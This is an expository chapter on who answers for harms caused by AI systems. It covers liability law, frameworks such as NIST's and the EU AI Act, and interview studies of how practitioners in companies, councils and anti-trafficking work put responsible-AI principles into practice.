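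The case for giving AI systems legal personhood is practical. Personhood would give a claimant someone to sue when no human was careless, and it could be useful if AI agents ever hold substantial money that belongs to nobody else. It would not imply that an AI system is conscious or deserves blame, any more than a company's legal status implies this about the company.

An AI system with legal personhood could not compensate anyone unless it had money. The law could require the developer to give the system a fund for compensating victims, but victims could equally recover from an insurance policy in the developer's name, which would not require a new kind of legal person. The developer might also put a small sum in the fund and refuse to pay more. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use electronic persons in this way to shield themselves from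 liability. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot shows why a company might like the idea. Until there are agents with wealth of their own, personhood would probably make it harder for victims to reach the people who profit from AI.

### Liability without blame

Compensation does not require blame. The United States pays people who suffer certain injuries from vaccines out of a tax on each dose, and they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault since 1974. Matthias thought that learning machines would leave harms for which no one could justly be held responsible. If "responsible" means blameworthy, he may be right about some cases, but the people harmed could still be compensated.

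When people harmed by AI go uncompensated, the cause is usually a rule that a legislature could change. It could make hospitals liable for their AI agents as they are for their clerks, extend strict liability to financial loss, or cover harm during testing. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps remain for AI agents, especially in the liability of those who develop the models. Such gaps result from political choices rather than from how machines learn. Some of those choices may be good ones, since every extension of liability costs somebody money.

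The most common objection to liability is that it deters innovation. The Hand formula suggests that strict liability should not make a company buy safeguards that cost more than the expected harm they prevent. Strict liability does make each sale more expensive, which is desirable if the product does more harm than good. The objection is more serious when most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. For example, a triage model might save many lives but earn its developer little, and a few large claims could lead the developer to withdraw it.

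Evidence from other industries on whether liability discourages innovation is mixed. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore reported in 1993 that American manufacturers with higher liability costs tended to innovate more, except where those costs were very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that lawsuits over medical implants in the late 1980s led to fewer new implants, because large suppliers of materials withdrew from a market that earned them little. A developer whose general-purpose model is a small part of many medical products might do the same. According to Jones Day, Germany and Sweden plan to keep the defence for undiscoverable defects partly because it preserves incentives to innovate and makes insurance prices more predictable. But patients then bear the losses from the least foreseeable failures. A public fund could protect both patients and developers.

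Another objection is that some companies are too poor to pay. Suppose the company that could prevent a $50 million loss for $200,000 has only $10 million. It can lose no more than that, so a 1% risk of the loss costs it an expected $100,000, which is less than the price of the safeguard. Stricter liability would not change this, because the company still could not pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance could, if insurers charged more to companies without the safeguard or refused to cover them. However, insurers may struggle to price new kinds of AI, and a large enough cyberattack could exceed what any insurer would cover. The European directive allows, but does not require, member states to compensate victims through special schemes when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money. So for the largest risks, governments also need the power to stop a company before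 anyone gets hurt.

The last objection is that a strict liability claim can end with a payment and no finding about how the developer behaved. If a developer ignored a warning and Paul lost his leg, he may want a court to say that the developer wronged him. A rich company may also treat such payments as a business expense. Settlements, too, end claims without a finding about conduct. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash in Tempe, long before investigators had described its safety culture.

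This is a good reason to keep other claims alongside strict liability, as the directive does by leaving national negligence law in place, but not to make every injured person prove fault. Paul needs money for a prosthetic leg now, whereas a finding of gross negligence could take years and should depend on evidence that the developer behaved very badly. If it turns out that the developer was careful, nobody will deserve condemnation, but Paul will still have been paid.

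## Turning principles into duties and procedures

Liability law can compensate Paul only after he has lost his leg. To prevent the injury, someone would have had to test the triage model separately on patients with diabetes, and a principle such as "avoid harm" does not specify that test or who should run it. For each project, somebody has to work out what the principle requires, assign the task to someone and check that it was done.

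### Why principles work better in medicine

The AI principles of the late 2010s resembled the four that medical ethics had used for decades, which are to respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this resemblance was misleading, because principles in medicine rely on four things that AI development lacked. Some of them have changed since he wrote:

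| What medicine has | What Mittelstadt found in AI development in 2019 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A common aim and a duty to put the patient's interests first | Companies owe their main duty to shareholders | Little change |
| A long history of professional norms | Developers come from many fields and share no account of good conduct | Little change |
| Proven methods for putting principles into practice | Methods tried mostly in universities | Many methods in use, with less proof that they work |
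| Legal and professional sanctions | No licence to lose and few ways to get redress | New laws, but generally still no licence |

The first difference matters because a doctor and her patient want roughly the same thing. A hiring program has no equivalent of the patient. The hospital pays for it and wants to fill vacancies cheaply, while the applicants want a fair hearing. Mittelstadt concludes that ethical decisions in AI are a competition between interests, while those in medicine are more cooperative.

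Medicine also developed its norms slowly, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules of the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The Tempe crash and the break-in at Hugging Face could also lead to norms for AI, but neither has yet produced a code that developers everywhere accept.

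The third difference has narrowed the most, since large companies now use methods that Mittelstadt knew mainly from universities. But his warning about those methods still applies. Widespread agreement on a principle does not justify any particular way of carrying it out, so people have to defend each step from "be fair" to a specific test.

On the fourth, new laws on liability and safety have increased the legal risks for developers. But a professional society can still do no more than expel an engineer like Clara, who can keep working without being a member, whereas a doctor who skipped a safety check might lose her licence. Mittelstadt suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems. He also cites a review of many studies, which found that a code of ethics had no discernible effect on misconduct unless the organisation enforced it and made it part of its culture.

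The comparison with medicine may make belonging to a profession seem more important than it is. Aircraft makers also answer to shareholders, and their engineers don't have the kind of relationship with passengers that doctors have with patients. Flying became safe largely because authorities must approve designs before aircraft carry passengers, and investigators study serious crashes. AI development might therefore manage without the first of Mittelstadt's four conditions if it had strong versions of the last two. Mittelstadt partly agrees, since he thinks regulation could give priority to the people affected, and he wants the ethics of AI to focus on organisations more than individual developers.

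### Responsible innovation and the Collingridge dilemma

Even a well-regulated developer faces a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Before the first sale, the developer of the triage model could have redesigned it in a few weeks. Once 200 hospitals have planned their staffing around it, a redesign would disrupt all of them.

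Responsible innovation, the approach that Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten set out in 2013, is an answer to this dilemma. It does not require anyone to predict the future accurately. It asks innovators to do four things throughout a project:

- **Anticipation:** ask "what if?" systematically, for example what would happen if nurses stopped checking the ranking.
- **Reflexivity:** examine their own assumptions, such as the belief that a patient who did not get worse was never in danger.
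- **Inclusion:** involve patients, nurses and others early enough for their views to affect the design.
- **Responsiveness:** change or stop the project in response to what they learn.

They tried the method on a geoengineering project. Its engineers planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, to test equipment that might one day spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The funders would pay for the test only if the project passed an independent panel's review. In 2011 the panel found that the team had dealt adequately with safety and legal compliance but needed to do more to explain the project, consider its future uses and find out what the public thought. The funders postponed the test, and the project's leader cancelled it the next year, partly because of a dispute over a patent application.

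Spraying a little water posed little danger, so the test would probably have passed an ordinary risk assessment. The panel could raise larger questions because its criteria included them, and its findings mattered because the funders controlled the money. An AI company that pays for its own research has no outside funder with that power, and a competitor may release a similar product while the company consults the public.

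AI also changes the dilemma. A developer can correct a model that runs on its own computers much faster than a city can move a motorway. But if the developer has released the model for anyone to download, as with the one Ruth and Clara adapted, it cannot recall the copies.

### The main instruments

Organisations use five main instruments to turn principles into work, and each serves a different kind of responsibility.

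An impact assessment asks, before anyone uses a system, whom it could harm and what the organisation would do about it. The EU's AI Act prescribes one version for some deployers. As the European Commission's *Article 27*, an online copy of the provision, sets out, they must describe:

- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
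- the specific risks to those people
- how humans will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

This is forward-looking responsibility, but it also affects who deserves blame later. A hospital that has listed the unfair rejection of mothers as a risk cannot afterwards say that nobody could have foreseen it. A hospital worried about blame therefore has a reason to keep the list short and vague, so someone outside the project should read the assessment.

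Documentation passes knowledge from one person to another. A "datasheet" records where a dataset came from and how people collected it, while a "model card" records what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. The company that prepared Paul's training records knew that nurses rushed patients with diabetes and a fever to a doctor, and a datasheet would have given it an obvious place to write this down. These documents help people perform their role-responsibilities only if someone reads them before an accident, though they can still help investigators find causes afterwards.

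A release gate is a point that a project cannot pass without approval, often from a review board. It gives particular people a duty and the power to perform it, and it makes each release somebody's decision. A gate would have forced Clara either to run her check or to invent a result. Gates work badly when the reviewers report to the manager whose product they are delaying.

Testing is part of the duty to take care. It also helps define that duty, because once most developers test medical models separately on patients with each common disease, skipping that test looks negligent. Ruth's case shows that a reasonable test can still miss a dangerous flaw, so people have to keep testing after release.

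The main purpose of incident reporting is to find causes. If the first hospital to find the rule about diabetes reports it, the developer can warn the others. But injury reports would not have exposed Clara's missing check, because her program hurt nobody. A good system therefore also collects reports of near misses and skipped checks, which people are more likely to submit if they don't expect to be punished for every mistake.

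### Two standards and one company's rules

Several frameworks combine these instruments. The best known in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary, and the agency is now revising it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the framework, divides the work into four functions:

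| Function | What the organisation does | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns and trains staff, and makes executives responsible for decisions about risk | Name a director who can stop the hiring program |
| Map | Studies the system's purpose, setting, benefits and risks, then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead | Ask whether it needs such a program at all |
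| Measure | Tests the system before release and regularly afterwards | Compare how often the program shortlists men and women |
| Manage | Decides which risks matter most and responds to them | Correct, restrict or withdraw the program |

Organisations can choose the parts they need, since NIST does not intend this as a checklist. Some of its detailed advice is demanding, such as testing a system in conditions like those of actual use, involving experts who did not build it in those tests, and writing down any risks the organisation cannot measure. Recording those risks is valuable because a manager who sees only that a program "passed" may assume the tests covered everything.

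The framework mostly assigns role-responsibility. Its main weakness is that each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. The hospital could decide that a small amount of unfairness is acceptable, although the applicants would bear the harm.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is stricter about procedure. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, adopts a policy, and assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people. It then compares its safeguards with a list of 38 and explains any it leaves out. Later it audits itself, its top managers review the results, and it corrects what went wrong, then repeats the process.

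An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the management system, not each product, so a certified company could still sell a biased program. But a company that repeats this cycle honestly shows something close to responsibility as a virtue, because it takes its duties seriously over time and learns from its mistakes.

Microsoft has internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard. The company says it organises this work by NIST's four functions and adds a central check before release that teams have dealt with the risks. Staff also write "Transparency Notes", which explain to customers how a technology works and what to consider before using it.

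Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a redesign of the standard, meant to let the company adapt its requirements to new capabilities while applying them consistently to models, platforms and applications. Mitchell's *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (2026) reports that the new version reflects the company's different roles in these three kinds of product. Distinguishing these roles is sensible because the team that trains a model can test its general abilities, but only the team that builds a hiring program with it can test how that program treats applicants.

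From July 2025 to June 2026, the company supported nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. It also supported more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", its term for uses that could, for example, affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, or cause serious injury. Reviews are so frequent that they are clearly a routine part of the company's work. The number of releases that reviewers delayed, changed or stopped would be better evidence of their power.

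### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act makes many of the steps in voluntary frameworks compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include programs for hiring, credit scoring and education. It divides the duties between the provider, which is usually the developer, and the deployer.

The provider has most of the work to do before the sale. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, a law firm's summary, lists continuous risk management, relevant and representative data, technical documentation and automatic logs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*, a copy of the provision on providers, adds a quality management system, registration, correction of faults and a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the requirements). Providers of hiring programs carry out this check themselves, without the independent approval that an aircraft needs.

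The deployer's duties mostly concern use. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them
- suspend use and alert the provider and authorities if following the instructions may create a serious risk
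- report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities.

The requirement of authority and support is good because it would rule out making a ward manager responsible for a program she can neither inspect nor stop. Keeping logs for six months may not be enough, because an applicant might need a year to learn that other mothers had the same experience, and the hospital could have deleted the logs by then. The act does call for longer storage when the system's purpose makes that appropriate.

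The impact assessment in Article 27 has a narrower scope, covering public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. A public hospital would therefore have to assess its hiring program, but an ordinary private employer would not. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the provision sets only a minimum, so national authorities may demand a more rigorous assessment from public bodies. Providers' duties, in contrast, are the same throughout the EU so that companies can sell their systems in every member state.

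### What the EU postponed

Most of these duties do not apply yet. On 29 June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced its final approval of a law that delays them:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring programs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
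| National "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out AI under a regulator's supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives a later date for the sandboxes, 2 December 2027, but agrees with the announcement on high-risk systems.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance harder than expected. This is a fair reason for the delay, since a duty should be clear before anyone has to perform it. But job applicants must wait another 16 months for protection the EU had promised them.

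Some will wait much longer, because the rules for high-risk systems will cover a system on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid the rules indefinitely. If the program is intended for public authorities, however, the company and its customers must comply by August 2030.

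The same law weakens the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their employees understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that a company now runs less risk if a particular employee knows too little.

Most of the act's transparency rules were not delayed and have applied since August 2026. The new law adds a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The new law should also help with fairness. To find out whether a program discriminates by ethnicity or disability, a company needs sensitive data that European privacy law normally protects. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under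 strict safeguards. The new law extends this permission to deployers, so the hospital could run its own test.

### From a principle to a record

Suppose the software company has promised that its hiring program will be fair. It tests the program on applications for nursing jobs from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The program shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women, so the selection rates are 30% and 21%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70.

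The company has decided to investigate any ratio below 0.8. This threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule", which American federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. The program fails the test because it shortlisted fewer than the 240 women needed to reach 0.8.

The number of applicants matters too. If the company had tested only 100 men and 100 women and found the same rates, a program with no tendency to favour either sex would produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in seven. With 1,000 of each, this would happen less than once in 100,000 tests.

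Choosing the ratio was also a moral decision. Suppose experienced nurses had judged 400 of the men and 280 of the women suitable for the job, and the program shortlisted only suitable people. It would then have picked 75% of the suitable applicants of each sex, and someone could argue that it was fair. But if the nurses had marked women down for taking time off to raise children, this second measure would repeat their prejudice. Mittelstadt warned that words like "fairness" hide such conflicts until people try to apply them. The company should therefore record why it chose one measure over the other.

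Next, the company must put someone in charge of the test. It chooses Amira, who leads testing and does not report to the sales director. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control." It recommends that companies be able to show who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what should make them step in, whom they can turn to and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. To give Amira a role-responsibility that she can fulfil, the company requires her to act if the ratio falls below 0.8 and lets only the chief executive overrule her, in writing and with reasons.

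Amira blocks the release. Her engineers find that the program lowers the score of anyone with a gap in employment. They remove this penalty rather than add points to women's scores until the ratio reaches 0.8, because adding points would leave the cause in place and might itself be unlawful discrimination. When they test the program again, it shortlists 29% of the men and 26% of the women, a ratio of about 0.90. Amira approves it for nursing jobs only, on condition that the hospital sends her its selection rates every month.

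Her decision could still be wrong. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 women had taken a career break to raise children, and the program shortlists 20 of them and 240 of the other 800. It passes because it shortlists 260 women overall, or 26%, but it shortlists only 10% of those who took a break. It might be penalising them indirectly, for instance by counting years of recent experience. Amira would find this only if she tested that group separately, which the first result gave her good reason to do.

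Finally, Amira records the program's version, the data, both test results, the reason for choosing the measure, the change her engineers made and the groups she did not test separately. She signs the record and sends a copy to the hospital. The record serves backward-looking responsibility. If a rejected nurse later complains, it will help an investigator find out which version scored her, what Amira knew when she approved it and whether a careful person would have done more. Because the record may help or harm the company, a company that wants to avoid liability may prefer to write little down. The legal duty to keep documents reduces that temptation.

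### Is this only risk management?

Critics object that all these procedures reduce responsibility to managing risk. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) argues that the field concentrates on making AI systems predictable and controllable and neglects what they could do for people. He points out that when the European Commission prepared the AI Act, it listed six problems for the law to solve, and only one concerned the danger of missing out on AI's benefits. Even that one was mainly about Europe's competitiveness. He wants policymakers to also ask how AI could expand people's freedom, meaning what they are able to do and the opportunities open to them.

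This criticism fits some frameworks better than others. NIST tells organisations to examine a system's benefits as well as its costs, and a hospital that follows this advice would have to consider that the triage model may save lives. Fourie thinks governments should keep the risk-based approach and add to it.

A deeper objection is that responsibility includes duties to particular people, which a risk assessment can leave out. A ratio of 0.90 may be within the hospital's tolerance, but a nurse the program rejected for raising her children still has a complaint. Risk management also tends to start after someone has decided to build the system. Mittelstadt criticises ethics initiatives for rarely questioning whether an application, or the business behind it, is legitimate, and for preferring problems that engineers can measure.

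The best reply is that managing risk is a large part of what responsible people do when their work can hurt others. A developer who cares about patients but never tests her model is not behaving responsibly, and a routine test would have helped Paul more than her concern. Procedures can also include questions unrelated to the size of a risk. The panel in the geoengineering project, for example, asked what the public thought of a harmless spray of water.

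Managing risk is therefore necessary, but it is only part of an organisation's responsibility. At its release gate, the organisation should also ask whether it ought to use AI for the task at all, and what it will owe people whom the system treats wrongly. Article 27 partly addresses the second question by requiring deployers to plan how they will handle complaints, but it does not apply to most private employers that use hiring programs.

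## What practitioners do with ethical principles

Amira could block the hiring program because she had a clear threshold, time to run the test and a rule that only the chief executive could overrule her. Social scientists have interviewed people who do similar work in real organisations, and many of the interviewees lacked at least one of these.

In *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice*, Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on responsible-AI guidelines and concluded that the guidelines currently fail to affect practice. They sorted the reasons into five groups: guidelines are abstract, values are hard to choose between and reconcile, success is hard to measure, the work of building a system is fragmented, and organisations lack internal advocates and accountability. Because this was a scoping review, which maps existing research, it cannot show how often each problem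 occurs. It also depends on the quality of the studies it covers, many of which used a few dozen interviews or fewer.

### Launches, metrics and volunteers

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews held in late 2019 with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. The interviewees had jobs ranging from engineering to law, and 21 were in the United States. Eleven did at least some of this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 did it alone.

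Most of the practitioners described organisations that acted only after bad press or under pressure from regulators. Some used the fear of bad press to get attention, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Product teams counted clicks, new users and revenue, so people who had prevented harm found it hard to show that they had achieved anything. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

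Rakova and colleagues found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, so the sample probably leans towards people who know each other and care about the subject. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, and the share of volunteers may be quite different now.

Staff paid to work on responsible AI also faced obstacles. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology and consulting firms, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because the staff had little authority and had to persuade colleagues to support each change. One staff member rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

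Product managers resisted anything that might delay a launch, and they often consulted the ethics staff only when a model was nearly finished. Companies also wanted numerical evidence. One intern had to look for proof that his employer would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw any. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff needed to persuade colleagues, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

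Ali and colleagues call the result "decoupling", meaning that an organisation's policies, daily practice and outcomes do not match. They also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is far too small to generalise from, but a team is unlikely to have much influence on products if the people managing them don't know the team exists.

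### The risk of speaking up

Without a procedure for stopping a product, the person who notices a problem has to decide whether to object and risk the consequences. One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had started his company's work on AI ethics. He left because he expected to become the whistle-blower if a problem surfaced near a launch, and he saw nothing that would protect him. Many interviewees thought speaking up was riskier for people from marginalised groups. They often mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

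The study cannot show how common such experiences are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or worries about privacy. The people under the most pressure may therefore be missing from the sample, though people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk.

Criticism can also stop without anyone threatening the critic. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied the "license to critique", their term for a person's sense that she may raise an ethical objection. They recruited 16 people in four existing teams, three from two large companies and one from an activist group. Each team played a card game for an hour and a half. Players combined a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts, and discussed what could go wrong. In interviews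 afterwards, 15 of the players compared the game with discussions at work.

At work, people often set an objection aside by calling it out of "scope". This ends the discussion politely, without denying that the objection is true. A participant recalled a colleague who raised the climate impact of large language models at a big meeting. The others' view was that they had been told to use the models and would do so. Participants also held back objections when managers were present, when they were new, or when an experienced engineer disagreed. One woman had heard that she was "too negative" and was saving her objections for what she cared about most.

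One company team was an exception, as its members said they could speak freely even though they played the game with their manager. They worked in a formal ethics team, which suggests that a manager's presence matters less when raising objections is part of the job. Activists also felt pressure, but it was pressure to be critical. One said she would have been sillier with a less critical group.

Widder and colleagues warn against applying their results to new settings without further study. All 16 participants had discussed AI ethics with their teams before, so the study does not cover workplaces where nobody raises the subject. The researchers also doubt that such games will change products, though the games may help people find allies.

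### What a checklist could change

Some of these problems might be smaller if raising concerns were routine. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, explored this idea with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. After 14 interviews, they held two rounds of workshops in which participants marked which items on a draft checklist would be easy or difficult for their teams. The researchers revised the draft after each round.

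Most fairness work at these companies depended on a few enthusiasts and on chance, such as an engineer spotting something odd. One participant said that without a set point for objections, "you can only do it by being this annoying squeaky wheel". A checklist could provide that point, so that anyone who spoke up would only be following procedure. Participants also thought a checklist would protect fairness work when time was short, because teams drop unofficial tasks first.

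Participants worried, however, that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking. Pilots had misused checklists in this way before several airline crashes in the 1980s, skipping items that seemed to repeat other checks. Several participants feared that teams would manipulate any numerical target, so the final checklist has none. Teams using it are expected to define their own fairness criteria and examine who might be harmed.

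Yet engineers often want a number. When one of the ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues recommended fairness tests, engineers asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Amira's case gives some support to both groups, because nobody could dismiss her limit as a matter of opinion, but an unfair program could still pass it.

Participants expected it to be especially hard to consult affected people and to check fairness after release. Teams that tracked revenue and speed once a system was in use often did not track fairness, even if they had tested it beforehand. Madaio, Chen and colleagues add in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that a resource meant for every kind of system may be too general for any particular team to use.

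The 2020 study did not test whether the checklist improved a product. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and they asked people about their own checklist, which may have made the feedback more favourable. A checklist also cannot stop a release unless someone has the power to act on the answers. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews, several groups recommended giving people at many levels of an organisation a veto that commercial considerations could not override.

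### Rules that staff cannot use

Local councils in the United Kingdom are a useful comparison because they don't have to launch products or please investors. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and other professionals between June and August 2025 about AI in public services, focusing on support for children with special educational needs and disabilities.

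Under national guidance, civil servants should never put personal data into public AI tools, but interviewees said that council staff secretly pasted confidential case notes into ChatGPT. One reason was that the rules were hard to find and full of jargon. Another was that councils, out of caution, were slow to approve a safe tool, so overworked staff used ChatGPT instead.

Interviewees also described a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to do it. This is the unfair kind of role-responsibility that the hospital gave its ward manager. Missed errors can do immediate harm. For example, a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. If she had not read it, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan.

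These councils need approved tools, staff who understand them, and short rules with examples of safe and unsafe use. More ambitious principles would not help much. Only some councils could afford good practice. According to a government review that one interviewee cited, only 2% of local public-sector staff have a background in digital technology or data.

The sample was small, and much of the evidence is second-hand. Officials described what other staff were doing, and professionals reported parents' fear that every child's support plan would start to look the same. The researchers did not interview parents as a separate group.

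### People who share a cause and still disagree

A lack of will, money or authority could explain most of the failures in these companies and councils. Lack of will is a weaker explanation in anti-trafficking work, where Do-Ngoc and Carmel found disagreement among committed people. They interviewed developers, researchers, law enforcement officers, charity workers and people in business between October 2025 and February 2026.

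They use two ideas from social science, institutional logics and moral economies. An institutional logic is a set of shared assumptions about what an organisation's work is for and what counts as doing it properly. For example, investigators treat trafficking as a crime that requires evidence, support charities treat it as a harm that people need protection from, and companies treat it as a legal risk in their supply chains. A moral economy is the set of values and feelings by which a group judges whether work is good or careless. An investigator might be ashamed of overlooking a victim, while a support worker might be ashamed of exposing one.

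Two interviewees' accounts show how differently people can act depending on these assumptions. One works for an organisation that makes a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. The designers assumed an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts and collects no internet addresses. Sessions reset after two hours of inactivity, a button lets the user leave quickly, and contracts limit what outside suppliers may keep.

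The other practitioner investigates crime on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities, by combining network records, advertising data and other sources. The investigator protects the data they hold, as European privacy law requires, but thinks privacy should not get in the way of finding victims: "I'm going to exploit those data points as I see fit".

The chatbot maker sees that a trail of data could lead an abuser to a victim, while the investigator sees that it could help the police find the victim. Telling both to respect privacy and prevent harm would not settle what either should build.

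Part of the contrast comes from their jobs. Someone building a chatbot for frightened people has to earn their trust, while the law often lets police look into people's affairs without asking them. But jobs do not explain everything. Another interviewee, who built tools for police and border agencies, thought that identifying individuals made a system far riskier, and accepted weaker investigations in order to protect human rights. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that an academic background and experience of several professions may explain the difference.

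They divide the path from a concern to a working system into four moments, and a concern can get lost at each one:

| Moment | How a concern gets lost | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nobody recognises it as a problem | Someone who works on investigations had almost nothing to say about racial profiling |
| Judgement | Something else outweighs it | A specialist in business software said that revenue had to come first |
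| Action | People lack the means to act, or leave it to others | A developer on a fellowship had no money or contacts for working with future users |
| Embedding in the system | The safeguard is too narrow, or the tool does not last | Organisations abandoned tools after staff left |

People move back and forth between these moments, and some concerns persist through all four. One team was building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation. Frontline staff wanted it to store photographs to help them tell apart workers with similar names. The developers left photographs out because they decided that storing them could endanger workers. An auditor examining the finished tool might never notice this safeguard, because it consists of data that nobody collected. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore recommend that developers record the options they rejected, and why.

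The investigator had safeguards too, including audits of where data came from and spot checks for bias. These make the results more reliable, but they do not address whether anyone should collect the data. Another interviewee, a technology developer, said that the ethics of a technology were up to whoever applies it, much as the toolmakers in Widder and Nafus's study did.

Practitioners who acted on their concerns usually had time, experience of more than one kind of work, or an official role that backed them. For example, a researcher at an international organisation could refuse to share victims' records with the police because protection was their unit's job.

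Do-Ngoc and Carmel sometimes infer a lot from a short answer. Asked about profiling, one person replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry." The researchers suggest that an investigator's outlook made the problem hard to see, but the person may simply have been careful in a recorded interview. With 14 people in such different jobs, nobody can separate the influence of profession from that of personality.

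### Is there a gap to close?

Most researchers describe these problems as a gap between principles and practice. On this view, organisations know roughly what their principles require but fall short of it. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) drew on 22 interviews from 2023 and found such a gap in how the BBC applied its principles of transparency and explainability. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper that attributes the gap partly to conflicting incentives within organisations and recommends impact assessments to help close it.

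Other researchers think the metaphor of a gap is itself the problem. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, point out that the problem persists despite the many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks produced to bridge the gap. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people work out what a principle means while dealing with particular data and users, so practice has no finished principle to fall short of.

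The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values*, a research group's account of its own article, similarly argues that people always narrow a principle when they act on it, as Amira did when she turned fairness into a ratio. The group suggests asking how easily outsiders' complaints could reverse that choice. It also asks why anyone starts with principles instead of starting with a problem and deciding which principles are relevant.

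The two views lead to different predictions:

| Situation | If there is a gap to close | If people work out the meaning in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams get the same principle, and enough time and authority | They make similar decisions | They may still decide differently, depending on their work and background |
| An organisation makes its rules more detailed | Practice moves closer to the principle | People have to interpret the new rules in each new case |
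| Nobody on a team has noticed a problem | Training or a better checklist reveals it | Someone with different experience is more likely to see it |

None of these studies tested the predictions directly. Researchers could test them by asking several teams to design the same system under the same principles and giving only half the teams extra time and a veto.

The long list of failed toolkits is weak evidence against the gap. The interviews suggest a simpler explanation, that companies gave people tools but not the time or power to act on the results. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) makes the related point that the barriers are systemic while most technical remedies are narrow. The anti-trafficking interviews are better evidence for the second view, because committed people disagreed about what they ought to do. But some of those people were also short of money and authority, which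 fits the first view.

Each view applies to a different part of the problem. When someone has noticed a danger and knows what to do about it, a firm duty and the power to carry it out should help a lot. The social worker, for example, needs time to read the summary, not a new theory of responsibility. Duties help much less when nobody has noticed the danger, or when protecting one person's privacy means failing to find another person.

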